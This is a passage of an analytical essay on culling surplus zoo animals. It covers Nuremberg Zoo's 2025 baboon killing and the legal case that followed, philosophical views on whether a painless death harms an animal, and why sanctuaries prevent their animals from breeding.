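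- In February 2024, the zoo announced publicly that it might have to kill some of the baboons. The Wales Ape and Monkey Sanctuary, through an activist group, and an animal shelter in Vienna then offered help, but neither completed the zoo's questionnaire about their facilities. The Welsh sanctuary's director called the questions insulting.
- EAZA staff and Nuremberg's director, Dag Encke, visited an Indian zoo in September 2024. They found good enclosures but could not establish where all of its animals had come from, and the Indian side later stopped giving useful answers.
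- A Slovenian zoo asked for eight baboons in November 2024. The programme's coordinator turned it down for the time being because its facilities were inadequate. Nuremberg offered to help improve them, but the Slovenian zoo withdrew in May 2025.

Some critics said the zoo would give animals only to places that agreed to breed them. The zoo denied this, although its questionnaire did ask whether the baboons would be able to reproduce and whether the new keeper would join the breeding programme.

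On 29 July 2025, the zoo closed for the day and killed twelve baboons, three adult males and nine adult females. Tiergarten Nürnberg's *Nuremberg Zoo reduces baboon group by culling them* (2025) reports that staff shot the animals in transport crates, and that two others died under gas anaesthetic while vets checked females for pregnancy. The group fell from 43 to 31, so the twelve must include these two, which would mean staff shot ten. Like Copenhagen Zoo, Nuremberg avoided lethal injection to keep the meat usable. Researchers received tissue and bones, and from 31 July keepers fed the meat to lions, tigers and other predators.

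Staff had chosen the animals by age, sex, pregnancy and value to research projects. Their scheme allowed them to kill up to 16, but they stopped at 12 to preserve the group's social structure. That left 26 adults, one more than the design capacity and three more than the minimum standard allows. The zoo was evidently willing to tolerate some crowding, so the legal question is how much crowding made the killing necessary.

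### The case against the zoo

The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing*, a press release from the day after the killing, announced a criminal complaint. The federation argued that a reasonable ground usually exists only when an animal is seriously ill or when its keepers intended it as food from the start. Nuremberg had bred its baboons for display and conservation, the federation said, so feeding them to lions afterwards did not justify the killing. This is persuasive, but the zoo's stated ground is population management, not the meat. The zoo says it used the carcasses because it already had them.

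The federation also doubted the conservation purpose, since nobody plans to release these baboons into the wild. The zoo accepts that no release project exists and describes its animals as a reserve in case suitable habitat becomes available. The animal protection group Pro Wildlife examined 35 years of the zoo's records and told the news agency dpa that 187 baboons had been born there and none had joined from outside. It concluded that decades of inbreeding had made the baboons useless as a genetic reserve. The zoo replied that some related baboons had arrived but not bred, and that it saw no signs of inbreeding problems.

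The Nuremberg group may be valuable to the European programme despite its inbreeding, because a closed group can carry genes that are rare elsewhere. Mean kinship measures this rarity. But the programme had no use for the surplus animals, and the Magdeburg courts did not accept that as a reason to kill.

The federation's best argument is that the zoo created the overcrowding itself. The zoo had an animal welfare committee looking for ways to limit the group's size from 2011. When the zoo stopped using contraception in 2018, it knew that transfers were difficult, and it let the baboons keep breeding. The zoo can reply that it had tried contraception and that ending all births would have ended the group. But it also had options between unrestricted breeding and none, such as temporarily separating some animals, which it lists as a possible tool but does not assess in detail.

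Tiergarten Nürnberg argues in its defence that a reasonable ground must be objectively reasonable but need not seem morally good to everyone. It consulted the city's veterinary and environmental offices, which agreed that the killing was lawful, and a veterinary official watched it. The offices' approval does not bind a criminal court, but it could protect the staff, because under German criminal law people are not guilty if they could not have avoided their mistake about what the law forbids. A court could therefore acquit Encke without deciding whether zoos may kill surplus animals.

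### What each zoo could show

Magdeburg had a better excuse for the births than Nuremberg, because its staff learned about the father's ancestry only after the mating. Nuremberg had years of warning that its group would outgrow the enclosure. Courts may hold this against Nuremberg, although its surplus in 2025 arose partly because transfers fell through.

Nuremberg did far more than Magdeburg to find alternatives to killing. Magdeburg's staff decided before the birth that nobody would take the cubs. Nuremberg searched for years, kept dated records, and visited one of the places that might have taken its animals. A prosecutor could still ask whether it gave up on the Slovenian zoo too early, but that zoo had asked for eight animals and Nuremberg wanted to place about 25.

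The Naumburg judges recommended sterilisation, which would have prevented the tigers from passing on their genes. It could not have relieved the crowding in Nuremberg, where most of the females that vets had treated were already infertile but still took up space. The Nuremberg zoo did castrate two male gorillas that were not needed for breeding, so that they could stay in their group, and concluded that it had no reasonable ground to kill them.

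The evidence of harm from overcrowding also differs between the two zoos. Magdeburg's cubs were newborn and had enough room for at least a year. Nuremberg's baboons already had less indoor space than the minimum standard requires, and the zoo feared another winter indoors. Nuremberg tells the public that overcrowding led to more conflicts and injuries. In the dossier where it published veterinary records of injuries per animal in different years, it writes only that overcrowding *could* increase aggression. Baboons also fight in uncrowded groups, so the lack of space is easier to prove than a link between crowding and injuries.

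Nuremberg thus has a much better claim than Magdeburg to have killed as a last resort. The weakness in its case is that a zoo that keeps breeding a full group will repeatedly run out of alternatives. The zoo may well win if a court looks only at the situation in July 2025, but its chances are worse if the court also considers the decisions since 2018.

### The investigation

Prosecutors had received about 350 criminal complaints by late 2025 (Resenhoeft, *Pavian-Nachwuchs in Nürnberg*) and nearly 800 by July 2026. That month, a spokeswoman for the Nuremberg-Fürth prosecutors told dpa that the investigation was continuing. It was still unclear whether there would be a trial. PETA (2026), which had also filed a complaint, demanded legal consequences and warned that German zoos would otherwise see the case as permission to kill. By early October 2026, there was no news of charges, a dismissal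 or a court ruling.

The zoo has continued to breed its baboons. Nine were born in the year after the killing, and seven of them died. In July 2026, the group again numbered 31, and the zoo saw no urgent need to act because the group's social structure was intact. The zoo is still trying to place animals elsewhere and has not ruled out killing more. After the first birth, however, it said it would wait for the legal assessment before making new decisions.

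## Whether a painless death wrongs a healthy animal

German law protects an animal's life as well as its wellbeing, while EAZA's culling policy treats lack of life as neither good nor bad. *Killing in the Name of 3R?*, a review of the ethics of killing laboratory animals, finds no general agreement among philosophers on how much an animal's death matters morally.

### The case that culling costs the animal nothing

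The usual defence of culling has six steps:

1. An animal's welfare consists of its good and bad experiences.
2. A dead animal has no experiences, and an animal that dies without pain or fear has no bad experience of dying.
3. So a zoo that has cared well for an animal and kills it painlessly takes no welfare from it.
4. If the animal loses no welfare, modest benefits to others are enough to justify killing it.
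5. Culling brings such benefits, because it frees places for animals that the breeding programme needs and lets the parents rear young.
6. So zoos may cull healthy animals.

Browning reports that several zoo biologists claim a culled animal loses no welfare. Powell and Ardaiolo, for instance, write that "culled individuals do not experience reduced welfare". The idea long predates zoo breeding programmes. In 1789, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote that people are better off for eating animals and that the animals "are never the worse", as Delon recounts in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*. Bentham thought that animals did not dread the future as people do, and that a butcher usually killed them more quickly than nature would.

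Jeff McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) traces a similar argument to Epicurus. The argument depends on what McMahan calls the "Existence Requirement", the principle that a misfortune can befall someone only while that person exists. The principle also implies that a murderer who painlessly kills a sleeping man does him no harm. Few people accept that, so a defender of culling has to explain why death is worse for people than for giraffes. The usual explanation is that people want to live to carry out their plans. But this implies that welfare includes more than experiences, which contradicts the first step of the defender's argument.

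### The animal's right to its life

Some critics would reject culling even if the animal lost no welfare. In *The Philosophy of Animal Rights*, Tom Regan writes that animals are aware of the world and that "What happens to them matters to them", whether or not they are useful to anyone. In his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, he calls such an animal the "subject of a life" and argues that it has rights. These rights limit what others may do to the animal, even for a greater total benefit. On Regan's view, a zoo may not kill a giraffe to free a place, however valuable the programme's goals are, because that would treat the giraffe as a means to those goals.

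Browning explains that rights can sometimes give way to stronger rights, but that a better breeding programme is not a right. Regan accepts killing an animal only when it would choose to die if it could, for example because of a painful terminal illness. On his view, zoos may therefore never cull healthy animals.

This position rules out more than many of Copenhagen's critics intended. *Individuals Matter* lists life, liberty and bodily integrity among the rights that advocates claim for animals. A zoo infringes the right to liberty by keeping animals at all, and arguably infringes the right to bodily integrity when it castrates them or implants contraceptives. So Regan's followers can't simply advise zoos to use contraception instead of culling. They would more likely tell zoos to stop breeding animals for captivity and look after the ones they have.

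Mary Anne Warren, in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, defends a weaker version of animal rights. She extends rights to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain, a larger group than Regan includes, but thinks "compelling realities" sometimes justify killing animals for reasons that would not justify killing people. Whether a full enclosure counts may depend on how it became full, which is also the weak point in Nuremberg's case.

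### Death as the loss of good years

Browning agrees with defenders of culling that welfare depends on experience. She still thinks a painless death can harm an animal, because welfare covers its whole life and includes pleasure as well as the absence of suffering.

Jensen (2017), in *How should death be taken into account in welfare assessments?*, traces the view that a painless death doesn't reduce an animal's welfare to a habit of measuring welfare at one moment. The culled animal is never worse off at any moment than it was before, so this method misses its loss. Jensen compares possible lives instead. Suppose a zoo kills a two-year-old giraffe that would have lived to 20 in a good enclosure. The killing made the giraffe's life worse if the longer life would have contained more good experiences and the additional years would have been worth living. This comparison also avoids Epicurus's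 objection, because it doesn't require the giraffe to suffer anything after its death.

When vets put down a sick animal, they compare the pain it would have felt with the absence of that pain, and conclude that death is better for it. J. W. Yeates, whom Browning follows here, points out that if death can benefit an animal by sparing it bad months, it can also harm an animal by taking away good ones. EAZA relies on the same kind of comparison when it tells zoos to consider culling rather than keep an animal in conditions that compromise its welfare, so it can't consistently treat death as neutral in every other case. *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* applies Browning's argument to farm animals and concludes that slaughter would harm them even if it caused no pain.

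There are two main objections. The first, from Penfold and colleagues, is that welfare doesn't accumulate, so a longer life is not a better one. If they mean that only average quality counts, this has an odd consequence. A zoo could improve the life of a contented old lion by killing it as soon as its best years were over, because the remaining good but less exciting years would lower its average. The second objection is that nobody can know what an animal's future would have been like. McMahan, in a 2002 book that Browning cites, answers that we can only estimate such things from probabilities. Zoos are well placed to do this because their studbooks show how long animals of each species live.

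The size of the loss is harder to judge. In *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, McMahan (2025) proposes that an individual's present interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit will be and how closely the individual is connected psychologically to its later self, for example through memories, intentions and character. These connections are strong in adult humans and very weak in newborn babies. On this account, 18 good years matter less to a young giraffe than to a young woman, even if each year is just as pleasant, and they matter less still to a frog.

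### When Browning would still allow a cull

Browning's argument makes culling harder to justify without ruling it out. She assumes that a zoo has already looked for good alternatives and found none, and then considers what could outweigh the harm:

- The animal's own prospects may be poor. Zoos often keep surplus animals in small, sparsely furnished enclosures away from the public, sometimes without others of their kind. If the animal's future would be mostly bad, killing it comes close to ordinary euthanasia.
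- Keeping the animal may cause others to suffer, through crowding, fights or disease, or because it uses money and keepers' time that would have done more good elsewhere. Browning also counts the breeding that other animals miss because the zoo is full.
- A surplus animal may get in the way of a conservation programme. This reason is strongest when the programme is effective and returns animals to the wild.

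Against culling, Browning counts the distress of keepers and the damage to visitors' interest in animals and conservation. Powell and Ardaiolo found that keepers disapproved of culling more often than managers did, especially the culling of primates and other animals that keepers tend to bond with. In a footnote, Browning also suggests that a zoo should not let any animal's welfare fall below a minimum merely to raise total welfare.

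Nuremberg's baboons meet these conditions better than Marius did, because they were already short of indoor space, while a bachelor group in Yorkshire had room for him. But whether an animal meets the conditions depends partly on the zoo's choices. A zoo that builds no good enclosures for surplus animals can truthfully say that their prospects are poor. Bekoff (2014) predicted in *Killing Healthy Zoo Animals Is Wrong* that some of the cubs born after Copenhagen's lion cull would also become surplus. If the zoo knows this when it lets the lions mate, a lack of places two years later is a weaker justification for killing the cubs than it would be if the lions had mated by accident.

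### Whether the animal owes its life to the policy

A defender of breed and cull can also point out that without the policy, the culled animal would never have been born. The essayist Leslie Stephen made this argument for eating meat in 1896, writing, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." The philosopher R. M. Hare agreed. He thought a short happy life was better for an animal than no life at all, and said he would rather be a trout on a small English fish farm than not exist.

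Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, replied that Stephen was trying to compare existence with non-existence. Someone who is alive can be glad of it, but nobody is waiting to be born who would be disappointed if it didn't happen. Delon similarly argues that life may be good for an animal without being *better* for it than never existing, because if it had never existed, there would be no animal to be worse off.

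Even if Hare is right that existence can be a benefit, it doesn't follow that whoever provides it may take it away. When the zoo decides whether to kill the calf, the calf already exists and has an interest in its remaining years, however it came to be born. Being glad to have been born is, if anything, a reason to want to go on living. Salt also saw that the argument would excuse almost any treatment of animals bred for a purpose, and that it would apply to people. A couple could have a child they planned to kill painlessly at ten, give the child ten happy years, and claim that the child owed those years to the plan.

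Defenders of culling can reply that zoos that are not allowed to cull will not breed, so the calf could only have a short life or no life. Those are the only options before the calf is conceived, but by the time it is two years old, the zoo can keep it, move it, or make room by stopping other animals from breeding. If none of these is possible, the lack of alternatives may justify the killing, but the fact that the calf exists because of the policy does not add to that justification.

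### Replacing one animal with another

Robert Lacy, a conservation geneticist, argued in 1995 that "culling one animal directly allows another to live", because the empty place allows another birth. Arithmetic gives his argument some support. A herd kept at 25 animals lives 25 animal-years each year, whether its animals live long or die young and are replaced. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good life therefore has no reason to prefer longer lives, and would prefer shorter ones if young animals have more fun or their parents enjoy rearing them.

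Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the "replaceability argument" and the moral theory behind it the "total" view. The rival "prior existence" view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On the total view, animals are like containers of pleasure, and breaking one does no harm if its contents go into another, though Singer warns against taking the image too seriously. Singer also observes that the total view seems to favour replacing people with a much larger number of small happy animals. The same reasoning has a consequence no zoo accepts, that it should probably replace its elephants with a larger number of mice.

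Yet Singer thinks the prior existence view leaves something out, and he uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why. One pregnant woman can spare her child a disability by taking a harmless pill. Another woman can avoid having a child with the same disability by waiting three months before she conceives. Neither does, and each has a disabled child whose life is still worth living. Singer thinks they have acted equally badly, even though waiting would have produced a different child, so the second woman's child has no complaint. If so, we must give some weight to merely possible lives.

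McMahan thinks the case doesn't support replacement. Each woman will have one child whatever she does, whereas a zoo that kills an animal to make room for another creates a life that otherwise wouldn't exist. He compares saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating someone who will live to 60. Each act provides 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that the reason to create a person is as strong as the reason to save one.

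#### Which animals are replaceable

Singer's own solution is that only some animals are replaceable. An animal that sees itself as existing over time can want to go on living, and creating a new animal doesn't make up for thwarting that wish. An animal that is conscious only from moment to moment has no such wish, so it can be replaced. Singer admits that it is hard to tell which animals belong in which group. Delon gives great apes and cetaceans as examples of animals that may see themselves as existing over time, so a zoo could perhaps replace a fish but not a chimpanzee. It is less clear whether a zoo could replace a giraffe or an antelope.

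The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on the chapter, doubted that the line is so sharp. A cow walking towards better grass wants something she can get only if she stays alive for the next few minutes. Gruen infers that any desire that takes time to satisfy gives an animal some interest in living. Her argument is persuasive, but the interest may be small. Reaching the grass matters much less than 18 more years of life, and it is unclear whether the cow has any desires about a future that distant.

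Protecting people while treating animals as replaceable is also difficult. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked Singer why satisfying new preferences could not make up for the ones a killing thwarts. Singer replied that creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. People don't make themselves thirsty just so they can drink. In a later response to commentators (National Humanities Center, 2011), he conceded that other goods can outweigh such debts, but maintained that an equally good new life does not cancel the debt a killing leaves.

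McMahan argues that the debt theory makes every life a loss, because everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding that happiness, love and knowledge have value whether or not anyone wanted them beforehand. McMahan replies that if such value can outweigh a new person's unfulfilled wishes, enough new happy people could also outweigh one existing person's wish to live. Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for a theory based on pleasure, which in its usual form also makes people replaceable.

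McMahan's alternative gives more weight to the interests of existing individuals than to the good of creating new ones, and it includes a rule against killing that becomes stronger as an individual's mental capacities increase. He concludes that in practice nobody may replace a person, but that many animals are replaceable in principle. This weakens Browning's position, because she uses his 2002 book to argue that a future animal's good life can't make up for the loss to the one the zoo kills. His later paper suggests that it sometimes can if the killed animal has only a weak connection to its own future, so her argument is stronger for apes than for frogs.

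Even so, this does little to support most culls in breeding programmes. The new animal typically has rarer genes than the old one, but those genes don't make its life more enjoyable. The zoo has to show that the conservation value justifies the death, without counting the new animal's happiness.

Singer once discussed whether it would be wrong to kill his family's dog painlessly and replace him with a puppy. Karen Davis, who ran the campaign group United Poultry Concerns, objects in *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* (2020) that this whole way of thinking leaves out the dog's own point of view. She also claims that killing always makes an animal suffer, even if it feels nothing, but this stretches the word "suffer" too far. Her main point doesn't depend on that claim and is close to Regan's.

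### Preventing a birth and ending a life

A giraffe killed at two has a shorter life than it would have had. A calf prevented by a contraceptive implant gets no years at all, but the common view is that this harms no one, because a loss needs someone to suffer it. McMahan agrees that never existing can't be worse for anyone, but he thinks we have some reason, independent of any such loss, to create happy lives. Even supporters of the total view need not object to contraception in a full zoo, because another animal will use the place.

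This answer leaves a puzzle that troubles both Singer and McMahan. If the calf that is never born loses nothing, it also gains nothing by being spared a miserable life, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong to breed an animal that will only suffer. Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation. The puzzle matters less for these culled animals because they have good lives.

Contraception, however, can damage the fertility and health of the parents, who already exist, and it takes away the rearing of young. Scientific American's *Ethics at the Zoo* describes the view of those who put the parents first, which is that parents whose calf disappears at the age when it would have left anyway cannot tell whether the zoo killed it or moved it to another zoo. This is plausible for many species, and it shows that a cull may do the parents little harm, but it leaves open whether the cull harms the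 calf.

DiVincenti, McDowell and Herrelko (2023), in *Integrating Individual Animal and Population Welfare in Zoos and Aquariums*, accept that the best welfare may require natural breeding, which would produce more young than zoos can house. Terry Maple, an expert on zoo animal welfare, doubts that not breeding amounts to poor welfare. He points out that dominant animals do most of the breeding in the wild and asks whether the weaker males have worse lives. His example fits surplus bulls better than females, since in many herd species most adult females breed. Browning thinks researchers need to measure how much animals lose by not breeding. Until they do, zoos are weighing an uncertain loss to the parents against the death of their young.

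### A pair that could have three calves

Suppose a zoo has a pair of hoofed animals of a species that lives 20 years. It can prevent them from breeding for 12 years, or let them raise a calf every four years and kill each calf at two. If the zoo let the calves live, it could give them good lives, but they would take places it wants for animals with rarer genes. If the pair breeds and the calves are killed, three calves will each live two years and lose 18, a total of 54 years lost.

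| Position | What the three deaths cost | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare moment by moment | Nothing | Breed and cull, if the parents benefit at all |
| Regan's rights view | Three violations that no benefit can justify | No culling, though Regan also objects to keeping the pair |
| Warren's weaker rights | Three violations that only a compelling need could justify | Contraception, unless there is such a need |
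| Browning's extended welfare | 54 good years | Contraception, unless the parents or the programme would lose a great deal |
| Total view | Nothing, if other animals fill the places | Breed and cull, if the parents benefit at all |
| McMahan | 54 good years, discounted for the calves' weak connection to their future | Depends on the discount and on how strong the rule against killing is for these animals |

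The parents have 24 years between them during this period. If rearing calves makes each of those years a quarter better, they gain the equivalent of six good years, against the 54 that the calves lose. Even if it made every year twice as good, they would gain only 24. The parents' benefit alone would justify the killing only if the calves' lost years counted for less than a ninth of their full value in the first case, or less than four ninths in the second. Adding the six years that the calves did live, as Hare would, raises the first threshold to two ninths. Nobody has measured the parents' benefit or the right discount, so these figures show only how far apart the parents' gain and the calves' loss are.

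The two positions that favour culling would disagree if the zoo had an empty place. On the total view, killing a calf would lose it 18 good years, but someone who measures welfare moment by moment would still see no loss. Marius's case was like this. Regan and Browning would disagree if the only place left for a calf were a cramped enclosure without companions. Browning might then accept a cull, but Regan would do so only if the calf's life were so bad that it would prefer to die.

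## Why sanctuaries do not let their animals breed

Regan's view implies that zoos should stop breeding animals and look after the ones they have. Sanctuaries already do this. They give permanent homes to animals from laboratories, circuses, farms, the pet trade and private owners, and nearly all sanctuaries prevent births. Unlike a zoo, a sanctuary can keep going without births, because new residents arrive as long as people mistreat or abandon animals.

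The United States has no broad legal definition of an animal sanctuary, according to *A Guide for Modern Sanctuaries*, so a petting zoo or a hunting camp can call itself a sanctuary. Standards for sanctuaries come mainly from a private body, the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries (GFAS), which accredits those that apply and pass its checks.

### What the rule requires

The *General Animal Care Standards* (2022) of the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries (GFAS) state that "there is no intentional breeding of animals in lifetime care." GFAS still listed these standards as current on its *Standards of Excellence* page in June 2026. Only non-profit organisations that do not trade in animals can apply to GFAS. A 2014 City of Toronto paper describes separating the sexes and humane contraception as two ways for a sanctuary to comply.

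The rule covers only intentional breeding, so an accidental birth does not break it. If an animal arrives pregnant, the sanctuary must care for her, and staff may take the infant away for hand-rearing only if its life or its mother's is in danger.

GFAS explains its reasons in its *Position Statement* on captive breeding (2023). Many animals that need a sanctuary were born in captivity in the first place, and breeding from them would only add to the number of captive animals or animals at risk. GFAS acknowledges that other organisations breed animals to save species, but says its own mission is to improve care for animals that need refuge. It makes an exception for breeding animals for release, and considers whether

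- the parents came to the sanctuary in the usual way, for example after a confiscation, and nobody took them into captivity to breed,
- the species is threatened or protected,
- the breeding takes place in the animals' country of origin,
- nobody forces the animals to breed, for instance by artificial insemination or by keeping them in cramped enclosures, and
- the sanctuary has identified places where it can release the young.

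GFAS generally rejects breeding animals only in the hope of releasing them later. Most zoo insurance populations, including Nuremberg's baboons, would therefore not meet its standards.

GFAS also forbids sanctuaries to kill animals to make room for others. It allows some killing that EAZA would call culling. A sanctuary may kill an animal that poses a high risk to people or other animals. It may also kill one whose treatment would cost far more than normal and overburden the sanctuary, if nobody else can take the animal. But it may not kill a healthy young giraffe just because the giraffe has nowhere to go. Under these rules, a full sanctuary can turn new animals away, move some residents elsewhere or prevent births.

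### How many rescues a birth displaces

The formula N = B × L also applies to arrivals. If a sanctuary has 25 places and its animals live ten years on average after they arrive, it can take in 2.5 animals a year. A calf born there that lives 20 years takes up a place for as long as two rescued animals would. One birth a year would eventually fill 20 of the 25 places and reduce rescues from 2.5 a year to one every two years.

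Sanctuaries have a better argument against births than zoos do, because the place they save goes to an animal that already exists and may otherwise go to slaughter or stay in a laboratory. A zoo that prevents a birth is usually saving the place for another animal it has bred or will breed. On the common view, a calf that is never conceived has lost nothing.

However, the argument supports keeping births rare better than it supports banning them. One birth every ten years would fill two places in the long run, and the sanctuary could still rescue 23 animals a decade instead of 25. Those two animals matter, but sanctuaries already turn animals away to protect their residents' quality of life. The Pig Preserve in Tennessee, for example, keeps about 100 pigs on 100 acres. It could fit many more, but it believes that pigs need space and freedom above all. If giving residents more space justifies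 some lost rescues, then letting them have a young animal in the group may too.

Another advantage of a strict ban is that outsiders can check it. Baby animals attract visitors, and critics of Copenhagen Zoo suspected that this was why it bred so many. If a sanctuary allowed a few births, an inspector would find it hard to tell whether it did so for its residents or for ticket sales. With a total ban, the inspector only has to find out whether staff took precautions.

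### Apes that might return to the wild

African ape sanctuaries differ from American ones because some of their apes could live in the wild again. In its *Standards Appendix For Ape Sanctuaries* (2022), GFAS asks sanctuaries to treat all arriving apes as candidates for release. It gives priority to those that have spent little time with people, and says sanctuaries should not release apes that are too focused on humans. Where release is possible, GFAS prefers reversible contraception. Where it is not, GFAS also accepts vasectomy and tubal ligation. It rejects castration and hysterectomy except to treat disease, partly because removing a female's womb and ovaries may change her behaviour.

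Preferring reversible methods makes sense if staff can't yet tell which apes will be fit for release. But this only helps if fertility returns, and most of the baboons treated with Implanon in Nuremberg became permanently infertile.

The growth of these sanctuaries was not well planned. An early workshop report published by CPSG, an international conservation planning group, credits them with preventing many needless chimpanzee deaths but describes confusion about their purpose as they rapidly increased in number and size. Conservation Evidence's *Pan-African Sanctuary Alliance* summarises a review of 17 sanctuaries in 13 African countries between 1970 and 2001. The reproductive rate was 14% for chimpanzees and 2% for gorillas, and the bonobos had no young. Contraception may not explain these low figures, because many sanctuary apes arrive as orphans and take years to mature.

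The Pan African Sanctuary Alliance's *We All Get By With a Little Help from Our Friends* describes an accidental birth at Chimp Eden in South Africa. The mother, Nina, did not know how to feed or carry her son. Staff demonstrated with a toy chimpanzee, which frightened her. Then a neighbour breastfed her own baby in front of Nina, who copied her straight away. The group welcomed the infant. Nina's case supports Clauss's worry about chimpanzees that grow up without seeing infants raised, but it suggests that a chimpanzee can learn quickly by watching a mother, even a human one.

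### The research chimpanzees at Chimp Haven

In the 1980s, the US government paid for breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research, which produced far more chimpanzees than researchers needed. The National Institutes of Health stopped funding new breeding in 1995 and made the halt permanent in 2007. In 2000, Congress passed the CHIMP Act, which set up a national sanctuary system for chimpanzees no longer needed for research. The sanctuary is Chimp Haven, near Shreveport, Louisiana, which ABC News' *Chimp Drama* (2007) calls the country's first federally funded retirement home for chimpanzees.

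Chimp Haven encourages its chimpanzees to live much as they would in the wild, but it does not let them breed. It wants to reduce the number of chimpanzees in captivity, according to PBS's *Louisiana Chimps Pregnant Despite Multiple Vasectomies*. Every male must have a vasectomy before he arrives, so that males and females can live together.

In January 2007, Teresa, a wild-born chimpanzee in her late forties, went missing and turned up later that day with a newborn. Fox News' *Retired Lab Chimp Gives Birth Despite Vasectomies for All Males* reports that staff collected hair from the seven males in her group for paternity tests. The father was Conan, and vets gave him another vasectomy. On Valentine's Day 2012, a worker found Flora, aged 29, holding an infant, and tests then showed that Ginger, aged 42, was pregnant too. Conan was the father of both infants, according to WWNO's *3rd surprise*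 (2012). ABC7's *Chimpanzees get pregnant despite vasectomies* explains that he was one of two males that had had the operation twice, the other because his records looked doubtful.

Chimp Haven then gave the males a more complicated vasectomy and put every female on birth control. It had 125 chimpanzees by then, according to WWNO's *Chimp Haven announces* (2012). Linda Brent, the sanctuary's president, told KVKI radio that when the precautions fail, the staff have a duty to give the infants the best possible life. Teresa's daughter Tracy, who was five in 2012, got infant half-sisters to grow up with.

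The precautions also have to continue as females age. Two of the three mothers were over 40, so Chimp Haven cannot count on age to end its females' fertility. Ginger had already had four infants in research facilities. In some other species, females become infertile after years without young, but these three did not.

Sanctuaries received more chimpanzees after NIH decided in 2015 to retire all of its research chimpanzees, following a federal ruling that made it much harder to keep them in laboratories. About a year after that decision, hundreds or perhaps thousands of chimpanzees remained in laboratories, roadside zoos and private homes, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Chimpanzee News Round Up*. A birth at a sanctuary could take a place from one of those still waiting.

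As laboratories empty, the queue will shorten and this reason will weaken, but the other reason, that an infant would spend its whole life in captivity, will remain. Chimpanzees in Louisiana have almost no prospect of release, and one born there might live for fifty years. Chimp Haven hoped to offer the naming rights to Ginger's daughter, later called Natalie, in return for sponsorship of $13,000 a year. If that is roughly what it costs to keep a chimpanzee, caring for an infant that lives to 50 would cost the sanctuary about $650,000.

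The government's population is therefore meant to die out. A chimpanzee conceived before the 1995 ban would now be at least 30. In 2057, Natalie would be 45, and any survivors from before the ban would be over 60, an age few chimpanzees reach. Unless younger chimpanzees arrive from elsewhere, the infants born by accident will outlive almost all the chimpanzees they grew up with. This is a reason to prevent single births, but a weaker reason to prevent several births around the same time, because those infants could keep each other company in old age.

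### Sanctuaries for farmed animals

Farm Sanctuary opened in Watkins Glen, New York, in 1986, and by the mid-2010s at least 50 sanctuaries of its kind were open to the public in the United States. The writer Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka examine them in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015). Their study draws on visits to six sanctuaries in Ontario, New York and Vermont, sanctuaries' websites, and the small literature about them.

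Almost all of these sanctuaries prevent breeding by sterilising the animals or keeping the sexes apart. Some also remove birds' eggs before they hatch. Donaldson and Kymlicka found three main reasons.

One reason is the animals' health. Farm breeds gain weight or produce milk and eggs so fast that many would fall ill if they lived to maturity. Breeders have given some turkeys skin so thin that a male tears a female's back when he mounts her. Females from dairy and pig farms may also arrive exhausted by repeated forced pregnancies. Preventing mating or pregnancy clearly protects these animals.

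Another reason is limited space. Farms in the United States and Canada kill between nine and ten billion land animals a year, so the queue of farmed animals waiting for sanctuary places, unlike the queue of chimpanzees, will not get noticeably shorter.

Sanctuaries also avoid breeding because they don't want to help continue animal farming. This reason is weaker than it looks, because farmers gain nothing from a lamb that is born in a sanctuary and will never be sold. A birth could still give visitors the wrong message, though. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry that sanctuaries already look like the farms in children's books, with red barns and separate pastures for each species, and lambs in spring would add to the resemblance.

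Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that reproduction needs limits, because a sanctuary that outgrows its resources helps nobody, but they object to banning it for healthy animals that want to mate and raise young. Their main comparison is with the residents of a refugee camp or a homeless shelter, whom they say we would not sterilise to keep beds free for others in need. They conclude that a shortage of places cannot by itself justify sterilising animals.

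The comparison is strongest against surgery on a healthy animal and much weaker against keeping a ram and some ewes apart for a few months. It also leaves out that refugees can understand that a camp is short of space and decide for themselves to delay having children. Sheep cannot do this, so if nobody limits their births, the lambs will fill the sanctuary. Donaldson and Kymlicka need the comparison only to show that the animals' own interests count against the ban, which it does.

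They list several such interests: companionship, sexual pleasure, caring for young and enjoying their company, and belonging to a stable community of different generations. An animal can satisfy many of these without having young of its own. A sterile male may still mate, some animals form sexual relationships with their own sex, and adults may raise rescued orphans. A sanctuary that regularly takes in young animals can therefore offer much of what the breeding ban takes away.

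Sterilisation can even improve some animals' lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Julie Ann Smith, who thinks that unneutered rabbits are so driven to mark territory, fight, mate and give birth that they can do little else. After neutering, their relationships become calmer and they show other sides of their personalities. This is a reasonable argument for neutering rabbits, but it would not apply to animals with gentler habits, such as a small flock of ewes with one ram.

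### Whether domesticated animals should continue to exist

Some sanctuary founders also hope that domesticated animals will die out. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that sanctuaries rarely give this reason publicly and that many celebrate life in mixed, multigenerational communities. The lawyer and philosopher Gary Francione openly defends the idea.

In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?* on his website Abolitionist Approach, Francione says that people must care for the domesticated animals alive now, both pets and farm animals, but should not produce any more. He thinks domestication is a moral problem even when owners are kind. One objection is that the end of domesticated animals would reduce biological diversity. In *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans*, Francione replies that people created these animals through selective breeding and confinement, so diversity in nature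 does not depend on them, and that domestication would not be justified even if it did. He thinks people should protect any wild relatives of these animals, mainly for the relatives' own sake.

More recent writers put the case in terms of power. LSE's *Pets and Power* (2025) draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thinks dependence is most dangerous when one side controls what the other needs and can give or withhold it at will. Pets depend on their owners in this way for nearly everything. Justice Everywhere's *The Ethics of Keeping Pets* adds that people create this dependence to satisfy their own wish for company, and concludes that we have a duty not to bring more pets into existence. Both works still support giving every living pet a good life.

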